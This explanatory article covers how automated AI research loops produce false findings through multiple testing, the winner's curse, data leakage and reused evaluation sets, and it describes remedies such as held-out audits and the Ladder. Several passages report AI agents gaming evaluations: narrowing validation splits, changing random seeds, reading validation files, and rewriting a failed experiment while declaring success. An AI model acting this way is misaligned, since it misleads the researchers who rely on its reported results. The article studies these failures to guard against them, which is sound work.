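# False Findings in AI Research Loops: Multiple Testing, Leakage and Evaluator Shortcuts

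## How an AI research loop works and how it can produce false findings

An AI research loop is a computer system that runs experiments one after another with little or no human involvement. It proposes a scientific hypothesis or a change to a program, runs an experiment, scores the outcome, selects what to keep and starts again. In most current systems, a large language model writes both the proposals and the code. Loops are usually used for machine learning research because its experiments need only a computer, but researchers have also used them for economic forecasting and robot navigation in simulation. Such a loop can run a hundred experiments overnight, and some of the findings it reports may be false. An improvement may disappear on new data, or an apparent discovery may be the result of chance or a flaw in the experiment.

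### One cycle of the loop

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, set out the cycle as a short algorithm and ran it on a forecasting problem. The task was to merge the predictions of 23 professional forecasters of euro area GDP growth into one forecast with the smallest possible error, starting from a published method that lacked a rule for choosing its settings. The working directory held four files: written instructions with the goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 experiments; a script with the forecasting method, which was the only file the agent could edit; a scoring program that the agent had to leave alone; and a log with one row per attempt. After the loop has scored the starting script, each cycle runs like this:

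1. The proposer, the part of the loop that suggests the next change, reads the log of earlier attempts and writes a new version of the script. This version is the candidate. The proposer here was Claude Code, a coding agent built on a language model.
2. The evaluator, the code that turns an experiment into a score, runs the candidate on fixed data. Here it computed the root-mean-square error of the forecasts over 65 quarters, and for each quarter it passed the script only data from the past.
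3. The loop compares this score with that of the incumbent, the version it currently keeps. If the candidate's score is better, by however little, the candidate becomes the new incumbent. If not, the loop restores the old version. This rule is greedy acceptance.
4. The log gets a new row with the score and the outcome (keep, discard or crash), and the proposer starts on the next candidate.

The data in step 2 are the selection set, which the loop uses to score candidates and choose among them. A held-out set is data not used to propose or choose candidates. Shin's selection set ended in 2016. Shin collected the figures for 2017 to 2025 only after three independent searches, totaling 661 experiments, had finished, and then scored each search's final method on them once. The errors below are relative to the simple average of the forecasters, a benchmark known to be hard to beat, so a value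 below 1 is an improvement on it.

| Search | Experiments | Relative error, selection set | Relative error, held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Run 3 looked 19% better than the simple average during the search but was 9% worse on held-out data. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out data. It was slightly larger for Run 2, which fell from 49% better to 19% better, but Run 2 still beat the simple average, so a badly overstated finding can still be real.

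Excluding the four quarters of 2020 makes Run 3's result worse (1.165), so the pandemic does not explain its failure. Some of the shrinkage in all three runs may reflect a change in the economy after 2016. The strongest method from the original study also got worse, from 0.916 to 0.974, although no agent had worked on it.

### Raising a score and testing claims

This loop's design comes from autoresearch, open-source code that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Karpathy's agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for a short fixed time on a single graphics processor, and keeps the edit only if one number improves. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, used a loop of this type to study how four-legged robots find their way past obstacles,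 and found that the loop drifted towards small refinements of the best configuration so far.

Such a loop produces one program and a claim that this program beats the one the loop started from. False commits are changes that the loop keeps although they bring no real improvement. They accumulate in the final version, and a reader sees only a single score that is too good. The final version's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out data.

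The AI Scientist, a system that Chris Lu and colleagues presented in 2024, generates research ideas and evaluates them. Systems of this type also analyse the results and write reports. They produce a series of claims, each of which can be true or false on its own, so the natural measure of error is the share of claims that are false.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a research loop in which six language-model agents divided the work of generating ideas, turning each idea into falsifiable hypotheses, planning experiments, evaluating the output, revising the idea or hypotheses after a failure, and outlining the paper. A separate coding agent ran the experiments. Three of the four research ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted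 48 of 254 valid submissions.

The system tended to declare success despite obvious failures. In one project, training hit its time limit with 1% of the steps complete, and the coding agent rewrote the experiment around a simpler method that could no longer test the original hypothesis. People, not the revision agent, stopped most of the failed experiments. Without them, a loop might have reported some of these experiments as findings, though four attempts are far too few to say how often that would happen.

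A loop can also combine the two designs. Zhang and colleagues kept the score in their later system but added a written prediction to each experiment, and the loop refuted roughly three quarters of its hypotheses.

Self-reported figures from Anthropic give some idea of how far laboratories now rely on AI to do research, although they cover all AI-led work and do not count research loops separately. Anthropic published them in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's Claude models "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, and about 30,000 agents were at work on its most-used internal platform at any one time. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.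 Anthropic does not claim full autonomy in any area it measured. It also acknowledges, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the news agency AP, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Those are the tasks a research loop can work on, because it needs an automatic grade to select by. The estimate is hard to check from outside because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

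### From one test to many

A loop that tests claims needs a rule for telling a real effect from a lucky result. The standard rule starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real effect or improvement. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The experimenter fixes a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and treats a result as significant when the p-value is no larger than that. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true.

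*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses a sign-flip test to compute a p-value. For each held-out example, the test subtracts the candidate's loss (a measure of its error) from the baseline's loss. If neither version is better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and computes the average each time. The p-value is the share of all the averages, including the original, unflipped average, that are at least as large as the original. A p-value of 0.03 means that random sign flips match or beat the candidate's advantage 3% of the time.

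It does not mean that the candidate has a 97% chance of being better, because that probability also depends on how many of the tested ideas were good, which the test does not measure.

A high p-value is only weak evidence that a method has no real advantage. On the held-out quarters, the one-sided p-values of Shin's three methods against the simple average were 0.177, 0.127 and 0.852. None is significant at 5%, even for the two methods that held up. The test would miss most real advantages because there are only 36 quarters and forecast errors carry over from one quarter to the next. Shin treats the values as descriptive. The success of Runs 1 and 2 is therefore less certain than it appears in the table above.

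A valid test has the property that, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below x is at most x, for any x between 0 and 1. One test at the 5% level then has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. Now suppose that a loop runs twenty independent tests at that level and that every null hypothesis is true. Each test comes out correctly with probability 0.95, so all twenty do with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

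1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 23% with five tests and over 99% with a hundred. The tests in a real loop are rarely independent, since the candidates share data and code. Dependence changes these percentages but not the average number of false positives, which is one in twenty tests of true null hypotheses and a hundred in two thousand.

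The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The simplest way to keep it at 5% is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, so two thousand hypotheses would need a threshold of 0.000025. Few real effects would meet that threshold, and a loop may not need one so strict if its users can accept a few false leads among many good ones.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is a looser standard. Let R be the number of discoveries, meaning all the null hypotheses that the procedure rejects, and V the number of those that are false. Then

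FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

where E stands for the average over repetitions of the whole procedure. The maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero, so that a run without discoveries counts as a run with no false ones. The ratio never exceeds 1 and is 0 whenever V is 0, so the FDR cannot be higher than the family-wise error rate. The two are equal if every null hypothesis is true, because then any discovery at all is a false one.

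The FDR can be much higher than the significance level. In an invented example, a loop tests 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, and each test detects a true effect 80% of the time. The loop makes 160 real discoveries, and the other 1,800 hypotheses yield 90 false positives at the 5% level. So 90 of the 250 discoveries, or 36%, are false, even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%. In Sargsyan's simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each one at 0.05 produced an FDR of 41%. Online FDR methods are designed to limit this rate by setting a new threshold for each hypothesis as it arrives.

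Greedy acceptance involves no p-value, but it amounts to a very lax test. Take a change that does nothing except reshuffle the noise in the score, and suppose the loop scores both versions afresh. The candidate comes out ahead about half the time, which corresponds to a significance level of 50%. (Against an old incumbent score that was itself lucky, the chance is lower.)

### Three routes to a false finding

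A spurious finding is an improvement or discovery that a loop reports when no such effect exists. It is a false commit in a loop that tries to raise a score, and a false discovery in a loop that tests claims. Bugs and botched experiments can produce spurious findings, as in any research, but three other causes are built into the way a loop works.

The first way a loop can produce a false finding is by selecting among noisy results. A loop might try 200 versions of a forecasting method that are all actually equally good, and keep the one with the smallest error over 65 quarters. That version won because it happened to fit those quarters, and its advantage disappears on later ones. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

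Protocol leakage occurs when information from the data meant to judge a result is used to produce that result, against the rules of the experiment. For example, a coding agent told to tune a classifier on one file might also load the validation file from the same directory. The classifier then does well on examples it has already seen, and a p-value computed from those examples is meaningless. Leakage can also come from a language model's training. Shin points out that the model may have background knowledge of the held-out period, even if the workspace never contained data from it.

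An evaluator-facing shortcut raises the reported score without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, an agent with write access to the validation code might remove the hardest examples from the validation set, which raises reported accuracy but leaves the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues write that single-score loops are known to narrow validation splits and to change the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run. Trying seeds until one scores well is a borderline case, since this shortcut works by selecting among noisy results.

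Correcting for one of these causes leaves the others in place. Multiple-testing corrections lower the threshold that a p-value has to meet, but they assume the p-values are valid, and leakage makes them invalid. Sargsyan writes that "no amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value." If the tuned classifier has memorised the validation examples, its p-value can be one in a million without any real improvement, which is below even the threshold of 0.000025. Adding more validation data that the agent had also read would only make the p-value smaller.

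An AI research loop can overfit even when the data is sealed off from it, because it can still use the returned scores to select results. If it keeps the best of 200 attempts, that attempt's score is partly due to luck.

Evaluator shortcuts can survive both correction for multiple testing and checks on held-out data. Suppose the evaluator is a language model that gives higher marks to longer answers, and the loop finds that longer answers score better. The gain is large and remains statistically significant after any correction. It is just as large on held-out questions, because it depends on how the evaluator marks answers rather than on particular examples, and the same evaluator marks the new questions. A perfect evaluator would remove the shortcut, but the loop would still be choosing among noisy scores.

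Greedy acceptance also makes leaks and shortcuts more likely to end up in the final result than their rarity would suggest. Real improvements to a well-tuned system tend to be small, while a leak can raise the score a lot at once. If one attempt in two hundred reads the validation file, that attempt may well get the best score of the night, and the proposer will then build later attempts on it.

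## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

The winner's curse affects any loop that keeps the best of several scores from a limited number of test items. A candidate's score on 16 questions, for example, depends partly on how good the candidate is and partly on which 16 questions it got, so the top scorer tends to be better and luckier than the rest. The curse gets worse with more candidates and fewer questions.

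Animal breeders have used the statistics of selection from noisy scores since at least the 1930s to predict how much of a selected animal's advantage its offspring will keep. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applied the same statistics to loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, and then measured how far the loops' reported results were from the true ones.

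### The size of the overstatement

Suppose the proposer writes K candidates in one round, which Hu and Tang call a generation. The evaluator marks the incumbent and every candidate right or wrong on the same n items. A candidate's measured gain is its share of right answers minus the incumbent's. The model treats this number as a sum of three parts:

- the candidate's true gain, which varies between candidates with standard deviation s;
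- the candidate's own error, from its luck on these n items, with standard deviation e;
- a shared error, which is the same for all K candidates because they all face the same incumbent on the same items.

The shared error raises or lowers all the measured gains by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate ranks first. It averages zero on items the loop has not used before. The measured gains vary around their average only because the true gains and the candidates' own errors vary, which gives a variance of σ² = s² + e².

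The largest of the K measured gains lies κσ above that average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only part of this lead is real. On average the real part is the fraction h² = s²/σ², the share of the spread that comes from true differences. The rest is luck, so the best candidate's measured gain exceeds its true gain by an average of

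(1 − h²)σκ

If four candidates have no real difference between them, then s = 0, h² = 0 and σ = e. The variance of a candidate's own error is roughly 0.05 per item when two candidates disagree on one item in ten, with one right and the other wrong. With 16 items, σ is then √(0.05/16), or about 0.056, and multiplying by 1.03 gives an expected overstatement of 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. With 256 items, the overstatement is 1.4 points. Sixteen times as much data only reduces it to a quarter because the error falls with the square root of n. Trying sixteen candidates instead of four on 16 items raises the overstatement to 9.9 points.

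If the candidates' true gains differ, with s equal to 5 points, then with 16 items σ rises to 7.5 points and h² to 0.44. In the log, the winner measures 7.7 points above the average candidate. Selecting it yields a real improvement of 3.4 points, and the other 4.3 are luck.

The formula describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop keeps it. Greedy acceptance adds a second filter, since the loop keeps a candidate only if its measured gain is positive. Suppose a single candidate makes the system 5 points worse, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. Its measured gain is correct on average. But the loop accepts it only when the error is above 5 points, which happens about 16% of the time, and the measured gain is then 7.6 points too high on average. The loop therefore logs an average improvement of 2.6 points for a harmful change. How often this happens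 depends on how many of the proposals are harmful.

### Most later rewrites are harmful

Hu and Tang tested this mainly with the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. Usually one model both solved the tasks and rewrote the instruction. The starting instruction was one short sentence. In each generation the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The three tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer expected (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers by intent (Banking77), and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on 600 held-out items for each task.

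In some runs they scored every candidate on the held-out items, including the rejected ones. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites beat the one-sentence starting prompt. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A larger, 14-billion-parameter proposer did little better.

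The model predicted the average overstatement of the first commits well. For 72 changes that loops accepted in their first generation, the measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection items, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average overstatement was 3.2 points against a predicted 3.8, and with 256 items it was 0.1 against a predicted 1.3. In single settings, the prediction was off by several points. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the average overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though that average covers only four commits.

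The main evidence comes from a study that Hu and Tang preregistered. They fixed the hypotheses and design in a dated plan before the first run, but finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of 336 runs were complete. Each greedy loop ran for 20 generations and reused one selection set throughout. Each cell below averages eight runs. All figures are in percentage points, and inflation refers to the final instruction.

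| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Banking77 is also the clearest case of a false finding, because with 16 items the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same.

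A larger selection set can also lead to a better final version. It clearly did on TREC, but not on GSM8K, and it requires sixteen times as many evaluations. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

### Competent starts and prompt optimizers

Loops that start from a bare one-sentence instruction can improve easily in the first step. When Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first generation produced 90% to 112% of the final gain on TREC and Banking77, and later generations added almost nothing. Research loops more often start from something that already works, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of its earlier runs.

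They also examined two published prompt optimizers, programs that automatically search for better instructions. GEPA has a language model reflect on failures and write new instructions. It scores the promising ones on the same validation set throughout and outputs the one that scores highest. MIPROv2 first creates a fixed pool of instructions, then searches it. Both use the validation set as a selection set. The table compares each optimizer's gain on that set with its gain on the 600 held-out items.

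| System and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop from competent start, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop from competent start, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA from one sentence, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA from one sentence, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
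| GEPA from one sentence, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from its own best program, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from its own best program, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The loop's first two rows are based on four runs per cell. Hu and Tang added four more runs per cell after seeing the results, so the combined test is exploratory, but the new runs gave similar results. Across all eight runs, the overstatement was 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77 with 16 items, and about 1.5 points on both with 256 items.

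This does not contradict GEPA's published results, which are accuracies on separate test sets. The danger is in reading the validation score as a measure of progress. A small validation set also did not make GEPA's final programs detectably worse. Given 2,250 evaluations from the one-sentence start, GEPA collected 91 programs with 16 validation items and 9 with 256. The real gain on TREC was about 19 points in both cases. The extra search seems to have made up for the poorer measurements. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed pool, so a smaller validation set does not let it search more, and its real gain on TREC was twice as large with the larger set.

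Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula assumes a fresh selection set, but GEPA builds new programs from ones that already scored well on the same validation items.

### Lock-in

When a loop reuses its selection set, any luck in the winner's score also affects later comparisons. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it scored 70% on the selection set. A better candidate, with a true accuracy of 65% and a score of 65% on that set, will lose. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, where a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates and the loop stops improving.

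Several of their measurements fit this account. With 16 items, the incumbent's inflation relative to the starting instruction's grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 points in generations 11 to 20. Changes accepted against an incumbent that had itself won on the same items overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the model for fresh items. A smaller overstatement would be expected if candidates first had to overcome the incumbent's luck.

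The net effect is still unknown, partly because the candidates are rewrites of the incumbent. If the incumbent's wording happens to suit the 16 items, a rewrite may keep that wording and get the same lucky boost to its score. The two errors then cancel in the comparison, and the rewrite faces no extra hurdle. The experiments did not isolate how much luck later candidates inherit.

It is also unclear whether the blocked candidates were worth having. In the late generations of the runs with full scoring, 16% of candidates improved on held-out items, but only 1.7% showed a measured improvement on the selection set. Most of the held-out gains were below 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, and may be noise. Only 2.3% of late candidates gained more than that.

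A hurdle may even help when most proposals are harmful. If every candidate lowers the true score by 2 points and the loop tests four candidates on 16 fresh items each generation, at least one will look like an improvement in about 83% of generations. With 256 items, the figure is 27%. Both figures use the error variance from the earlier example and ignore the shared error. A loop that accepts these apparent improvements gets steadily worse while its log records only gains. Hu and Tang compared loops with and without fresh items in one setting, with three runs of each. The loops with fresh items accepted about twice as many changes (33 against 16) but had a smaller real gain (14.4 points against 21.3). Three runs of each are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

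### An audit on 64 unused items

A direct remedy is to set aside some items that are never used for selection, and to score only the starting version and the current version on them. Hu and Tang did this with 64 items after 19 generations. Scoring both versions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

Across 151 such runs, the loops' reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the error to 5.7 points. The real gain averaged 6.2 points, so one audit of one loop is often not precise enough to distinguish a real improvement from none. Doubling the audit set to 128 items reduces the error to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

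The audit is most useful when the selection set is small. For loops that selected on 256 items, the self-reported gain had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for a 64-item audit, but it was still 1.8 points too high on average.

The loop can also correct for this bias without new items by estimating h² from its own records and shrinking each accepted candidate's lead over its generation accordingly. With 16 items, this removed nearly all of the average bias, but under greedy acceptance the errors in the corrected gains ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across individual settings. Shrinkage corrects for each candidate's own luck but not for the error that candidates share, which includes the luck the incumbent has accumulated on a reused set.

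All these numbers come from tests of short instructions for tasks with fixed right answers. Hu and Tang did not test loops that rewrite code or act as agents, and their largest proposer had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's leading systems. A better proposer may find more real improvements, but that alone does not make the scores reliable. When the 14-billion-parameter model wrote instructions for the 1.5-billion one, the real gain on TREC with 16 items rose to 26 points, but the final score was still 22 points too high. Agents add another source of noise because they can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. If that noise differs between candidates, the formula predicts a larger winner's curse.

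### Audits of agents and self-trained models

Three other audits from 2026 address parts of this problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies loops that rewrite an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model. A loop that tries five harnesses on a set of tasks also attempts every task five times, so a fair comparison gives an unchanged harness five attempts at each task too.

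The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The original harness solved 67.6% of the tasks with one attempt. With five independent attempts and unit tests to pick out a successful one, it solved 82.0%. The evolved harness solved 69.7% with one attempt and 79.0% when any of five attempts counted. Repeated attempts explain most of the apparent progress in harness design.

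The team then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose the best using 10 more and tested it on 34 unseen tasks, where the average gain was 0.0 points. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. With one attempt per task, the evolved harness had gained only 2.1 points on the tasks used to evolve it, so there was little gain to carry over to new tasks. With only 34 test tasks, each worth almost 3 points in a run, the test could also have missed a small real gain.

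Harness rewriting did much better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, letting the agent revise its whole harness as it played raised the score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Both sides had the same budget of actions and could count their best score, so extra attempts do not explain the difference. But the aim was to do well on each particular game, and the experiment does not show that a harness evolved on one game would help on another.

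A loop's good result can also come from one lucky run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments with web-browsing agents that write lessons from each task into a memory for later tasks. On 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three identical runs were 4.4 points apart for an agent without memory and 7.8 points apart for one using a memory method called ReasoningBank. Across two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without in 17 of 24 cases. Each standard deviation is a rough estimate from three runs, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single case.

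On the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank improved the average success rate by 1.5 points, which was not significant (p = 0.23). The benchmark's standard order happens to run from easier to harder tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the gain became a loss of 4.5 points. They found a possible reason in the saved memories. When a map site failed to load, an agent estimated the distance with a formula, sometimes got the right answer, and saved the trick as a lesson. The earlier the lesson was saved, the more often the agent used it. Giving the memory writer the grading criteria, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss.

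Selection can produce false gains even when a system does not change. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, asked whether a model that trains on its own answers learns to solve new problems. A common measure takes the problems that the original model failed in all of, say, 128 attempts, and counts how many the trained model solves at least once. They tested this measure by evaluating the same Qwen3-8B model twice on 60 competition mathematics problems, without any self-training. Of the 25 problems the model failed in the first evaluation, the measure counted 7 (28%) as gains in the second.

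The measure selects problems that the model may have failed by chance in the first evaluation. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and if it does, it still has a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the average false gain was 17.6% and the highest was 36.4%. Models trained on their own answers scored between 16.7% and 36.4%, within the range that an untrained model produces by chance.

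Xu and colleagues first tried requiring two successes instead of one. This gave no false gains in the original comparison, but an average of 5.8% across all 110 comparisons. They then pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tested each problem with a correction for the false discovery rate. When they held out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test found no gains. Training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved rarely or never, and self-training improved results on 0 to 2. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

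The eleven baseline evaluations required no extra runs, since every training experiment had begun by testing the untrained model. An estimate based on only a few such baselines could still be unreliable. With four, the estimated rate of false gains under the two-success rule ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used.

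## Reusing the same evaluation data for many rounds

Most research loops score every candidate on the same selection set because good evaluation data is scarce. The winner's curse formula assumes fresh items and a single round of selection. When the set is reused, each round's scores influence the next round's proposals, so the candidates can gradually come to fit the particular items in the set. This can happen even if the proposer never sees the items, because every score carries some information about them.

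Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, meaning that the results an analyst gets from a dataset influence which questions they ask of it next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of the problem. A year later, the same six researchers addressed the reuse of test data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015).

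### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose a researcher writes down k classifiers before seeing any test data and then scores them all on n items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, limits the chance that any of the scores is off by more than ε:

P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 items and 200 classifiers, all the scores are within 6.7 points of the true accuracies with 95% probability. With 2,000 classifiers, the margin grows only to 7.5 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

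A loop has no fixed list of candidates. Its fifth candidate depends on the first four scores, and a different selection set would have led to a different fifth candidate. The bound therefore has to cover every candidate the loop could have proposed after any sequence of results. If the earlier results fit into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ such sequences, and Dwork and colleagues show that the bound on the failure probability grows by up to that factor. Even if the proposer learns only "accept" or "reject" in each round, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences over 200 rounds. The guaranteed margin for 1,000 items is then 27 points, compared with 6.7 for a fixed list.

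### The random-guess attack

Such large errors can really occur. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack on machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers for a test set and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A slightly strengthened version, for n yes/no items, works like this:

1. Submit k random labelings of the items and record their scores.
2. Flip every answer in each labeling that scored below half, so that a score of 48% becomes 52%.
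3. Answer each item by a majority vote of the k labelings.

A random labeling of 1,000 items is right on 500 on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or 15.8. The average distance from 500 is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or 12.6 items. After the flips, the labelings are therefore right on 51.26% of the items on average, a small advantage that accumulates in the vote.

With 100 labelings, an item gets an average of 51.26 correct votes, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right if the item gets more than 50, and 50 is about 0.25 standard deviations below the average, so the vote is right about 60% of the time. With 1,000 labelings, an item gets 512.6 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. Half the votes is now 0.80 standard deviations below the average, and the vote scores 79%. In general,

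score of the vote ≈ Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. On fresh items the vote is right half the time, since it contains nothing but guesses.

Selection alone inflates the score much less, since the best of 1,000 random labelings would score about 55%. The other 24 points come from using the scores to build a new submission.

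Blum and Hardt discard the labelings that score below half instead of flipping them, which leaves about half as many votes and gives scores of about 57% and 71%. They proved that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √(k/n). In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. That score became strongly biased, while the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, rounded scores to five decimal places, far too precisely to hide the information the attack uses.

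A loop does something similar to submitting random guesses when it tries many small changes, keeps the ones that score slightly better and combines them, even if no one intended this.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

One remedy is to reuse the data but return less information about it. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the test data. The analyst can do anything with the training set. For each candidate, Thresholdout then takes these steps:

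1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it only confirms that they agree.
3. If they are far apart, it reports that the candidate overfits and returns a score with carefully calibrated random noise.

When a candidate doesn't overfit the training set, Thresholdout gives the analyst only one bit of information about the holdout set, so the check adds little risk of overfitting to it. Thresholdout also adds noise to hide the influence of any single item, a technique from differential privacy, which was originally a way to publish statistics without exposing individuals. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size.

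This method allows only a limited number of failures, and a proposer that keeps overfitting the training set will use them up. The noise is also a bigger problem with small sets, where each item makes up more of the score and takes more noise to hide. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions from n items in the worst case.

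A second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no. If at most five of 1,000 answers report a failure, there are about 8 trillion possible sequences of answers. Telling them apart takes only 43 bits, compared with the 1,000 bits that unrestricted yes/no answers could carry.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler:

1. Score the new candidate.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a fixed margin, publish its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, as the new best.
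3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.02 allows only about fifty updates, however many candidates there are. Each time a random labeling in the attack sets a new record, the next record becomes less likely, so the attacker soon learns almost nothing new. In the simulation, the Ladder's error under attack stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

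The drawback is that a real improvement smaller than the margin looks like no improvement. The formal guarantee is also weak for small sets. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 items, the theorem guarantees an error below about 36 points at 95% confidence, which is too large a bound to be useful. Lowering it to about 8 points takes 100,000 items. A practical version sets the margin from the item-by-item differences between the candidate and the best version, at roughly the 15% significance level. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic because it ignores both the adaptive choice of candidates and the number of tests.

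Greedy acceptance resembles a Ladder with a margin of zero, but it usually reveals more because the log the proposer reads also contains the scores of rejected candidates. Running several agents in parallel weakens the protection further. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten agents that share their findings but have separate Ladders are in the same position as one participant with ten accounts.

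### Setting data aside

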